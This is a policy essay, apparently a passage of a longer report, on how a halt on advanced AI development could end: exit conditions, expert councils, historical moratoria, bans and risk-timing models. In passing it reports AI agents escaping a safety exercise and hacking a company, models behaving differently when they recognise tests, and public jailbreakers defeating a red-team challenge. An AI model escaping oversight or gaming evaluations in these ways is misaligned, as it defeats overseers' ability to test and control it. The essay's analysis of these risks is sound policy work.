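The problem is smaller where people or computers can verify a result without trusting whoever produced it. For example, AIs could invent a way to reduce a measurable kind of cheating, and human researchers could test it on models they already understand. In Alexander's best case, AIs would design a new, more mathematical kind of AI that people could prove to be aligned. But people would still have to judge whether the proven statement covered everything that mattered.

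Some of that judgment is philosophical, and no experiment can settle it. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of its authors agreed that making AIs good enough at philosophy might be very difficult and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The author hoped that many people would have years to work on the problem with roughly human-level AIs. That would be an advantage over a rushed project, though people who discuss philosophy with an AI for that long may also come to share its mistakes.

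Plan A's last steps would give AIs a decision that most other proposals leave to people. Once people were very certain that their AIs were aligned, perhaps around 2040, they would give the AIs final control of things like nuclear weapons. The AIs could then advise on when to build a superintelligence, and Alexander would wait until 2100 if they said it would take that long to be sure. The AIs would then be doing much of J's job, but people would first have had to decide that the AIs were fit to do it, either without the AIs' help or with help that people couldn't yet trust.

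## Can an institution decide without an agreed test?

If nobody can write a test for solved alignment in advance, governments could appoint a body to decide later. Institutions often work this way. A jury can find that a driver was careless even though no law lists every careless act, and its verdict settles the case even if some people disagree. But a wrong verdict in a driving case harms only a few people, and an appeal court can often correct it.

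Finke wrote one of the few studies of how an agreement to limit AI should end. In the study's scenario, the NATO countries and China cap the computation used to train an AI system, then raise the cap in steps as certain conditions are met. No government can switch off another's chips, so a government that breaks the agreement mainly risks its reputation. A few countries stay outside the agreement and can still build some advanced AI, though they are much less able to do so than the members.

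### What makes a good exit condition?

Finke judges exit conditions by four standards:

- accuracy: the condition tracks whether people have dealt with the risks, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it
- verifiability: all the parties can tell whether the condition holds
- preservation of sovereignty: a government can still get out if it changes its mind about AI
- precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements

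Accuracy and verifiability tend to conflict. Anyone can check a date, but it contains no information about safety, while progress in alignment research is relevant but hard to measure. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that feared AI less would care more about their freedom to leave.

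These are the paper's ratings:

| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
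| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that a new body writes later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

(In the text of the paper, the precedent for having no exit condition is low, not medium.)

Finke doesn't add up the ratings, but in a rough calculation, the highest-scoring condition depends on how the criteria are ranked. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and all criteria have equal weight, the time limit scores highest with 9 points, and preparedness ties with two other conditions at 8. If accuracy counts four times, sovereignty three times, verifiability twice and precedent once, preparedness scores highest with 23, and the time limit gets 19.

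"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with problems such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and mass unemployment. It gets the only high rating for accuracy because it concerns the right subject. But Finke says how to measure it is an open problem, so nobody has yet written the condition that received this rating. A bad measure of preparedness could be less accurate than a date.

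Incidents are much easier to count. One database that Finke cites recorded 370 in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious people. But a year with few incidents under the cap would be weak evidence of what would happen without it, and somebody who wanted the halt to continue could cause incidents on purpose.

### What earlier treaties say about ending

Finke surveyed eight sets of agreements on nuclear arms, warships, missile defence, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None contains criteria for ending the whole agreement. Their exit clauses mostly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

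Several arms control treaties let a state withdraw after "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests. The state that wants to leave decides whether such events have happened, and others may not accept its decision. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many other members still don't recognise the withdrawal. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the threat of attacks by terrorists and rogue states.

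The absence of success tests is not very surprising. The governments that banned biological weapons did not plan to allow them again once scientists had made them safe, so they had nothing to test for. Most supporters of a halt until alignment is solved do want the halt to end, so they have few models to copy, and the survey isn't evidence that a condition for ending it would fail.

A treaty with no exit condition can end too. Under the general law of treaties, the parties can terminate any agreement if they all consent. J would then be the group of governments that signed, and they could use whatever test they liked.

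### Asking a council of experts

The parties could also appoint a council of experts in AI safety and raise the cap only with its approval. This would fill a gap in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which depends on a scientific consensus but names nobody to declare one.

The choice of members could determine whether the institution declares the problem solved. AI safety specialists know the most about alignment, but many entered the field because they were already worried. Engineers who build AI systems also know a great deal, but many would earn more if the halt ended. If each government appoints its own members, it can pick scientists who already agree with it.

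Adding experts to a council can make its decisions better or worse. Suppose that 15 experts vote on a yes-or-no question, that each has a 70% chance of being right, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right 95% of the time. If each expert has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right just 21% of the time. Both cases follow from a result that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. So if the systematic flaw that Bowkis and colleagues see in human judgement about future AI is bad enough, a larger council will make worse decisions. Experts who have read the same papers will also tend to make the same mistakes, and 15 of them may then be little more reliable than one.

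The parties must then decide what to ask, and Finke considers asking for a forecast of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the next 25 years. The council would compare the chance with and without the agreement. As printed, the rule ends the agreement if the agreement substantially lowers the risk. This must be a slip, since lowering the risk is the best reason to keep the agreement. A sensible rule would end the agreement when it no longer reduces the risk by much.

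Such a forecast covers everything that matters, but no government could check it. Governments might also weigh the dangers differently from the council. One might care more about unemployment than about rogue AI, and another might accept a risk that the council would not. Finke expects governments to see the council's power as a limit on their sovereignty and to be less willing to sign.

Narrower questions are easier to answer. The parties could list specific research problems, like the prize problems in mathematics, and ask the council whether anyone had solved them. One problem might be to build a capable AI whose outputs researchers can fully explain from its internal workings. Another might be to build one that resists every attempt to make it produce harmful material.

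An experiment described by Finke shows how the second item could go wrong. Developers paid testers to attack an AI system for about 3,000 hours in total. The testers often got harmful answers, but none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. The developers then opened a similar challenge to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded on all ten. If the rule had required only that no paid tester succeed on all ten, the council would have had to approve a system that the public could defeat within days.

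The council also needs a rule for settling disagreement. Suppose nine members estimate the risk of extinction at 0.1%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and the parties have agreed to end the halt if the risk is below 2%. The halt would end if the council used the median estimate, which is 1%, but continue if it used the average, which is about 16%. Requiring unanimity to end the halt would also keep it going, and would let a single member prolong it indefinitely. The parties can't work out which rule to use from the science of alignment. They would have to choose one before they saw the estimates, or everyone would argue for the rule that gave the answer they wanted.

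Some people have a lot to gain from how the institution decides. Finke expects AI companies to put substantial effort into satisfying the condition, whatever its drafters intended, and warns that others may work to keep the halt even after AI has become safe to develop. A country that is behind might prefer a longer halt because it could catch up in chips. Alignment researchers also have a stake, because governments have a reason to fund them if ending the halt depends on their results. The parties could ban council members from holding shares in AI companies, but they couldn't find members who knew the subject and had no stake in it.

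As a cheap first step, Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese experts about which risks they see and which remedies they find promising. The survey would probably produce many contradictory answers today, but it would at least show negotiators whether a consensus was close.

### When the developer is the judge

At present AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to pause. They have the best information, because they can examine their models before anyone else can. But a delay costs them money, while most of the benefit of avoiding a disaster goes to other people.

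Anthropic's commitments show how weak this arrangement can be. In 2023 the company published a policy to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, cited this decision when it organised a public statement in November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

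The change has a reasonable defence. If a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead, the pause may make the world less safe. Finke describes a race in which each AI company wants, or claims to want, to slow down but would be overtaken if it did. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would favour a slower pace, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

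Even if that defence is right, a promise the company can withdraw is a poor substitute for a halt. Anthropic changed the rule without having to show anyone that its models were safe enough. Under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, one government could not make such a change without the other's consent. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if necessary, but outsiders have only his word for it.

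Companies could contribute without being the judge. They already publish conditions that a model must meet before release, and Finke would like them to work out which conditions would be *sufficient*, so that a treaty could use them. This asks much more of them, because a company can refuse to release any model that helps people make biological weapons and still not know whether a model that passes that test is safe in other ways. An outside body would also have to check the list of conditions, since the companies would profit from leaving something out.

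### Restrictions now, exit conditions later

Because nobody can yet say how much preparation is enough, Finke recommends an agreement in two stages. Governments would impose the cap at once and set up an organisation to propose the conditions for raising it. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the governments still couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

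A government could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The notice period is four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so the members would have time to respond if an outsider bought enough chips to catch up.

The design borrows from the ozone treaties. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments mainly committed to research, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, so Finke would set the restrictions first and leave only the exit conditions for later.

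Leaving the decision to a new organisation solves a problem for negotiators, who might otherwise argue for years about the meaning of "safe" while companies trained ever larger models. But the organisation's staff would still need a definition of success and a way to recognise it, and they might be no closer to either after five years.

Finke expects them to see during that time how the restrictions affect safety research, which would help them write realistic conditions. They could also pay teams to satisfy a draft condition dishonestly, and rewrite it whenever a team succeeded. But they couldn't test the condition on an AI much more capable than the cap allows.

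The delay could also make agreement harder. When the halt begins, neither the United States nor China knows which of them a given condition will favour in five years, so both have some reason to choose a fair one. By the deadline, their officials would know which wording helped their own companies. A government eager to resume would also have the stronger position, because it could end the halt by refusing both the conditions and an extension.

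Finke accepts this bargaining because it prevents the organisation from imposing conditions that are too lax or too strict. If unanimous agreement seems unlikely, the treaty could require approval from only some members. That would make a decision more likely, but whoever chose those members would strongly influence it.

An institution could also restrict dangerous abilities instead of compute, for example by banning any AI that can copy itself without help or carry out serious cyberattacks. Such a ban might not need an exit condition, because it would never apply to safe systems. But Finke notes that nobody has a definition of these abilities that a determined company couldn't get around, and so prefers a compute cap, which inspectors can check.

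### Three subjects, four moratoria

Governments have made other activities wait for a future finding or policy:

| Moratorium | What would end it | Judge | Original timetable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear plants in California, 1976 | A demonstrated and approved way to dispose of the waste | A state commission, subject to the legislature | None | Still in force after 50 years |
| Commercial whaling, agreed in 1982 | A vote to change the catch limits, after a scientific assessment | The International Whaling Commission | Assessment by 1990 | Still in force |
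| U.S. funding for some virus research, 2014 | A new policy | The U.S. government | Less than a year | Ended after three years and two months |
| U.S. funding for some virus research, 2025 | At first a new policy, then also guidance and a review body | The U.S. government | Policy within 120 days | The policy took 441 days and did not end the suspension |

### California's nuclear plants

California's condition is the closest of these to a success test. The state's energy commission must find that a "demonstrated technology or means" exists for disposing of high-level nuclear waste and that the responsible federal agency has approved it, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal website. The commission then reports to the state legislature, which can reject the finding, as a court explained in 1979 in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development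 Commission*. The state therefore can't end the moratorium this way until a federal agency it doesn't control has acted.

Even this wording leaves room for argument. The California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020) describes the moratorium as lasting until the federal government "implements a solution", which suggests a working waste site. The law itself refers to a demonstrated technology that the federal agency has approved, which seems less demanding.

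The electricity company PG&E challenged the law in a case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court. According to the law journal article *Preemption*, the Court upheld the law because the state was trying to avoid economic uncertainty, not regulate radiation safety. States can therefore defend a halt on grounds largely unrelated to the danger most people associate with the halted technology.

The moratorium has also survived in the legislature. Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026), written by opponents of nuclear power, counts half a dozen bills in twenty years that tried to get around it. A state Assembly committee killed the latest in April 2026. In Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026), one campaigner links renewed interest in nuclear power to the demands of AI data centres. But Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate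 the original agreement to close the Diablo Canyon plant, said no utility in the state had shown "the slightest interest" in building more at such a high cost. The moratorium may have lasted partly because few companies wanted to build new nuclear plants.

### Whaling

In 1982, governments in the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 to stop commercial whaling from the 1985/86 season. According to the commission's *The 'moratorium'*, two of the reasons were that scientists lacked the information to set safe catch limits and that members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all.

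The text adopted that year, published in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, set all commercial catch limits at zero. It committed the members to assess the effects by 1990 and "consider modification" of the rule, but they did not say what result would lead them to change it. Countries that wanted to hunt whales could read the ban as temporary, even though countries that opposed hunting had promised only to consider changing it.

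The scientists did much of what the members had asked when they designed the Revised Management Procedure, a cautious method for calculating how many whales people could catch without depleting a population. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) records that the members had accepted a draft specification of the method. But the members wanted further steps, including a system of inspection, before whaling could resume, and they have never put the method into their binding rules.

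Changing those rules takes three quarters of the votes. The moratorium passed in 1982 with 78%, and removing it would also take three quarters. If all 89 current members voted, 23 could block its removal. The latest attempt to reopen commercial whaling failed in October 2026, when Grenada withdrew the resolution on the last day of the meeting (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

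Some countries avoided the rule. Norway and the Soviet Union objected in time, and the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* shows that Norway's and Russia's objections still stand, so the zero limits don't bind them. Japan withdrew its objection in the late 1980s, but left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

The whaling moratorium stayed in place even as the science improved, because the disagreement was only partly about science. An AI halt could persist for the same reason. Suppose researchers solved alignment, but one government feared mass unemployment or an American monopoly on superintelligence. If the treaty's only official question was whether alignment was solved, that government would have a reason to keep finding fault with the evidence.

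### Virus research

Gain-of-function research changes a virus or other pathogen so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, usually to learn how dangerous it could become. In October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause would last until officials finished a "deliberative process" and adopted a new policy. A board of biosecurity advisers would draft recommendations, and scientists would discuss them at a conference. Officials planned to finish in less than a year.

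On 19 December 2017, NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended a pause that had lasted more than three years. The same day, the health department issued a framework for reviewing risky proposals one at a time. Officials could end the pause while scientists still disagreed about the danger because they only had to agree on how to judge each project, not on whether the research was safe in general.

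That agreement did not last. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new suspension in the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), to last "at least until" officials had written a stricter policy. They had 120 days but published it more than ten months late, as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy keeps the suspension in force until federal agencies have issued guidance and set up the new system of review. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the planned start, but one clause of the policy gives the agencies until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance.

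The policy resembles the two-stage design in that the new review body writes its own criteria. This body must decide which potentially dangerous projects are in fact dangerous, and the government will not fund those. Research counts as dangerous if it could produce one of seven outcomes, such as making a virus more transmissible, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines that phrase as an event with "a substantially negative outcome" or effects, which is nearly circular, but it also gives examples, such as a surge in patients that prevents hospitals from working properly.

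*New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (SEJ, 2026) reports that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared the vague wording would make it less clear which studies the government would fund. A researcher who guesses wrong can lose federal funding for up to five years. Many will probably avoid borderline projects, so the rules may stop more research than intended.

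### How an AI halt would differ

In all these cases, the condition for ending the halt was easier to judge than whether alignment is solved. Engineers can test a waste container, biologists can count whales, and the 2014 virus pause needed only a policy to end it. Yet every official timetable slipped, and two of the moratoria have lasted for decades. A review date for an AI halt would therefore be weak evidence about when the halt would end.

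The pressure to lift a ban would be far greater with AI. California could get electricity from other sources, and most countries could do without whale meat, but companies and armies expect enormous advantages from more capable AI. Because the nuclear and whaling bans have lasted so long, they may make an AI halt look more durable than it would be.

Gaps in coverage would also matter more in an AI halt. The American virus pauses applied only to federal funding, so privately funded and foreign laboratories could continue. Norway's whalers can keep hunting without making the moratorium useless, because each whale that other countries spare still survives. But an AI halt might protect no one if a single country outside it built a superintelligence that nobody could control.

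The whaling commission could also correct a catch limit that was too high, because scientists would see the population fall and the members could lower the limit before the species disappeared. The virus policy allows for revision at least every four years. J could make similar corrections while raising a compute cap in small steps, but it could not reverse its approval of a system strong enough to resist them.

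## Does a simple moratorium avoid the problem?

A simple moratorium has no success test, so J never has to decide whether researchers have solved alignment. It can be permanent, last for a fixed term, or run until the parties agree to end it. But people will still disagree about whether AI has become safe enough, and they may have to settle that later without agreed rules.

### A permanent ban

A permanent ban doesn't require a definition of "solved" or evidence that anyone has met it. It suits people who think nobody should ever build a superintelligence, because no discovery about alignment would change their minds.

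A permanent ban would be a loss to anyone who would want a safe superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures that loss in lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. If he is right, keeping a ban after it had become unnecessary would lead to tens of millions of preventable deaths a year. But if superintelligence would still kill everyone, the ban would be well worth keeping. Nobody can estimate the harm a ban does without some idea of how close researchers are to solving alignment.

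The world is also not safe without superintelligence. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander (2023) put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. He thought that if nobody ever built advanced AI, the next hundred years had a greater than 50% chance of ending in catastrophe or steep social decline, most likely through engineered diseases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since decline is much less bad than extinction. He still supported short, carefully designed pauses.

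A later Congress could repeal even a permanent ban, such as the one that Sanders and Casar propose. If a company announced in 2040 that it knew how to build a safe superintelligence, legislators would have to decide whether to believe it, without a definition or standard of evidence from the ban's drafters. The ban would at least put the burden of proof on the company, which is an advantage over a halt that ends by itself.

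### A fixed term

A fixed-term moratorium replaces J with an end date. The drafters only have to choose the length of the term, but a good choice depends on how quickly research will reduce the danger. When the term ends, governments have to decide whether to renew the halt, and the obvious question is whether AI is safe enough yet.

A short moratorium may achieve very little. Alexander described a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous. The organisers couldn't find anyone to argue for a plain six-month pause, although many participants had signed the open letter asking for one. Most people expected AI companies to need more than six months to prepare their next big training runs anyway.

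Some participants preferred what Alexander called a surgical pause. It would begin just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study, and last no longer than the careful developers' lead over their rivals. In his example, a West with a two-year lead over China would pause for slightly less than two years. But this would require a judgment about safety at the start of the pause as well as the end, because someone would have to recognise that the next model would be dangerous while the current one was not.

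A moratorium could also be renewed indefinitely. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. It could happen even if everyone acts rationally, because decision-makers are rarely very old or very ill and so may personally gain from waiting a few more decades. Their successors will be in the same position. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent endless delay, but he worries about a single international body with wide discretion over timing.

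### A halt that lasts until the parties agree

Governments that can end a halt by agreement don't need a shared test. One might rely on its scientists and another on an opinion poll. This makes the halt easier to agree to, but each government must still judge safety for itself, and it may misreport that judgment to get a better deal.

The rules for leaving largely determine whose answer counts. The most reluctant government decides if ending the halt takes unanimity and nobody can withdraw, but the least worried one decides if anyone can withdraw. Suppose two governments each have an independent 5% chance of leaving in any year, and the halt ends if either leaves. It then has a 36% chance of lasting ten years and a 13% chance of lasting twenty, while alignment research might need thirty.

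The incentive to cheat may also grow with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI development together. Both gain from the pause, but each could gain more by secretly continuing, so they pay for inspections. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret project would need less and less time to overtake the frozen frontier, and the other country would have less time to respond. Deterring cheating therefore takes more and more inspection. In the main example, after 18.9 months the necessary inspections cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of inspection extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

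These numbers come from an invented scenario in which computing power doubles every six months. A halt that also froze chips and data centres would slow the process, which is a good reason to restrict hardware as well as training.

### What would the moratorium forbid?

Even a permanent ban needs a definition of what it bans. Its drafters can define this by how much computing power a developer uses, what the system can do, or what harm it might cause.

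A FLOP limit is the easiest to apply. In Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre wants definitions of prohibited AI to be as crisp as possible and points out that auditors can count compute with little ambiguity. Manufacturers could design chips that stop after a licensed number of operations.

But compute is only a proxy for danger. The limit could block a huge model that only forecasts the weather, and allow a smaller one that can hack into banks. As *The Closing Window* (2026) points out, governments would also have to keep lowering the limit as training became more efficient. To decide how far to lower it, officials would have to judge which systems are dangerous.

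A definition based on harm is closer to what people worry about but much harder to enforce. The lawyer Katalina Hernandez criticises proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025). If the only proof that a system belongs in the banned category is the extinction itself, a court can never apply the ban in time. Courts do apply vague terms in ordinary law, such as the line between murder and manslaughter, but their mistakes there don't threaten civilisation.

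Hernandez wants AI laws to use thresholds like those in nuclear agreements, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The AI equivalent might be a system's ability to copy itself, acquire resources on a large scale or systematically deceive people. She fears that if nobody works out such thresholds, legislators will settle for compute limits and company lawyers will find ways around them.

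She is right that a law can't wait for the harm. But AI is harder to regulate than plutonium. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays the same, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls to a third every year. Plutonium also weighs the same whether or not an inspector is present, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### Do today's models already count as superintelligent?

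The bill that Sanders and Casar propose shows how much depends on the wording. Their summary defines a system as superintelligent even if it only matches people across a broad range of tasks. They announced the bill on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

Astra arguably already meets this definition. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believes Astra has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. OpenAI also quotes the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system handles unfamiliar environments, as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels. Anthropic's Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which no human had managed alone.

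The case against is that success on one test or in one subject doesn't show ability across a broad range. When Epoch AI tried recent models on its own work, the models ranked their own output above better work by people, a serious weakness in almost any job. The definition also doesn't specify which humans to compare a model with. Astra might match a typical adult on a hundred kinds of office work and still fall short of the best specialist at most of them.

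Other descriptions of the bill are narrower. The sponsors' press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", and Stan's account of the bill's text is similar. A prosecutor would have a decent case against Astra under the summary's wording but a weaker one under these descriptions.

The difference matters because Sanders and Casar want up to twenty years in prison for violations and a federal agency that would "supervise the destruction" of superintelligent systems. A broad reading might require officials to destroy products the public already uses, while a narrow one could let companies come very close to superintelligence before the permanent ban applied to them. The industry's everyday vocabulary doesn't help. According to Android Authority, Brockman said AGI had stopped being a trigger in OpenAI's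 contracts and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

The definition's other test is whether a system could disempower humanity. This test avoids Hernandez's objection because officials could act on evidence of the ability before anyone used it. They already have some evidence of lesser abilities. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. But hacking one company is very far from disempowering humanity, and nobody can safely run a realistic test of whether a system could do that.

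Under a permanent ban, officials have to judge whether a system is superintelligent rather than whether alignment is solved. This is easier, because a system that can do a task can usually demonstrate it. Drafters can make it easier still by having officials choose which systems to examine based on compute and which to forbid based on abilities.

### The jump at expiry

The best-known objection to a temporary halt is that chips and ideas accumulate during it. Developers then use them all at once when it ends, so AI progress comes in a sudden jump instead of gradually. Alexander thought gradual progress was safer because people can find faults in weak systems before they build strong ones. If available computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, it would grow about 1,000-fold during a five-year halt.

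How many chips and ideas accumulate during a halt depends on what it covers. The 2023 letter would not have restricted chipmakers, whereas the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would restrict chips and research too. The evidence about ideas is mixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) compares past innovations with possible caps on computing and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in algorithms dramatically. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which new ideas come from experiments that need computing power. In its illustrative forecast, slower growth in computing delays the arrival of an AI that succeeds at half of month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. But the link between computing and ideas is an assumption of the model, so the forecast is weak evidence that a halt would stop ideas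 from accumulating.

The extra chips could even be useful. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a laboratory that spends half its computing power on making AI more capable. If it pauses that work for a year while its computing power quadruples, it can then follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power and spend much of the rest on safety. The stockpile is dangerous mainly if developers use it to go faster, which competition would encourage them to do.

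Governments could prevent a sudden jump in compute by phasing the halt out. Suppose they tripled the cap on the day the halt ended and again every six months. Using up a 1,000-fold stockpile would take seven increases over three years. An automatic schedule requires no finding about alignment. But the cap would rise even if a new system had tried to sabotage its developer the week before, unless somebody had the power to stop the increase, and that person would need a way to judge when to do so.

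### Losing ground, and stopping without a plan

Another objection is that careful developers obey a halt while careless ones catch up. In Gan's example, a country that is six months ahead and stops alone loses its lead after twelve months. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower has less to copy as the gap closes. A national ban would therefore provide only limited time unless other countries joined. Sanders and Casar acknowledge this, since their bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls.

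Some supporters of a halt reply that people can stop first and work out how to end the halt later. They argue that if continuing would probably kill everyone, being stuck in a halt is much better, and that the halt gives people time to find a way out.

This is a strong argument for starting a halt when the danger is close, but a weaker one for ignoring how it would end. Governments may be less willing to sign an agreement with no visible end, and people may lose patience with it. Bostrom warns that a pause that comes too early could seem pointless and leave people less willing to pause again when it would help more. A halt could start before anyone has decided what would end it, but someone would have to decide that before support runs out.

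### When is another year worth it?

J could stop asking whether alignment is solved and ask each year whether one more year would do more good than harm. A simple rule is:

*Keep the halt for another year if the expected fall in catastrophe risk, multiplied by the loss from a catastrophe, is greater than the benefit forgone that year plus the expected cost of the halt collapsing.*

For example, suppose that a catastrophe would destroy 1,000 units of value, and that each year without superintelligence forgoes 5 units. Suppose also that the halt has a 10% chance of collapsing in any year, and that the resulting race would add 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The expected loss from collapse is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 10 units a year. Adding the 5 units forgone gives 15, which is 1.5% of 1,000, so another year is worthwhile only if research lowers the risk by more than 1.5 percentage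 points.

If the risk is now 20% and each year's research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, the risk falls by 2 percentage points in the first year, 1.8 in the second and 1.6 in the third. It would fall by less than 1.5 in the fourth, so J ends the halt after three years.

At that point the risk is still 14.6%, so nobody could say that researchers had solved alignment. The rule works without a complete solution, but it may allow a frightening amount of risk. Much of that comes from the danger that the halt will collapse. If it could not collapse, J would wait fourteen years and the risk would fall to 4.6%.

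Bostrom works out a similar rule for people alive today who want to live as long as possible. He assumes the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. On these assumptions, launching immediately is better than never launching if the risk of extinction is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, which is more than 40. If people would gain only 20 extra years, the limit falls to 33%.

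In his basic model of timing, people should keep waiting as long as

*p* × *r* > *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) − *m*₁

Here *p* is the current risk, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying now (1 in 40), and *m*₁ is that yearly chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). The left side is the yearly fall in risk. The right side is roughly the chance of dying during the year and so missing a launch that would have succeeded. The model leaves out the danger that a halt collapses.

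The next table compares the invented example with the waits that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives for this model. In both, research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| Risk of catastrophe now | Wait in the invented example | Wait in Bostrom's model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 3 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 12 years | 9.4 years |
| 95% | 18 years | 15.5 years |

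### The estimates that the rule needs

When to end the halt depends heavily on the estimate of risk. Someone who accepted Dalrymple's lower figure of 5% would end it at once, while someone who agreed with MIRI would wait for well over a decade. A wrong estimate could be very harmful. If J in the invented example believed the risk was 20% when it was really 50%, J would end the halt after three years, when the true risk was 36%.

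J also has to estimate how much another year of research would help. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Very slow progress gives strange results. If the risk is 50% and research removes only 1% of it each year, the best choice in Bostrom's basic model is to launch at once, because waiting achieves so little. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years. With no progress at all, the same 3% discount changes the best choice from launching at once to never launching.

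J therefore needs to compare ending the halt with never ending it, not only with waiting one more year. Suppose that in the invented example a world without superintelligence is worth 400 units, after allowing for the chance that a permanent ban fails. Ending the halt is then better than a permanent ban only if the risk is below 60%. If research stalled while the risk was still above 60%, J should keep the ban, even though another year of waiting would achieve almost nothing.

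Bostrom leaves future generations out of these calculations and acknowledges that including them could justify very long delays. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who considers an AI catastrophe a serious threat to his own life, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent.

Suppose that, in the invented example, counting future people made the loss from a catastrophe a hundred times larger but left the benefit forgone each year unchanged. J would wait 57 years if the halt could not collapse, but only seven with the original 10% yearly chance of collapse, because a collapse would endanger future people too. People who care most about future generations therefore have the most to gain from making a halt hard to break.

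Tests are more useful under this rule than under a success test, because they only have to improve J's estimate. In one of Bostrom's models, the true risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and a system's chance of failing a test equals its risk. The average risk starts at 50%. Passing one test lowers it to about 20%, and failing one raises it to about 80%. But tests help in this way only if dangerous systems usually fail them, and a system that recognises a test might pass it however dangerous the system is.

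Finally, looking only one year ahead can lead J to stop too soon. If researchers expect a breakthrough in five years and little before then, J should consider the five years together. Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress just after developers build AGI, when researchers can study the actual system, so he would move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is meant to keep developers well short of that point. The choice between these plans depends on whether people could control such a system while they studied it.
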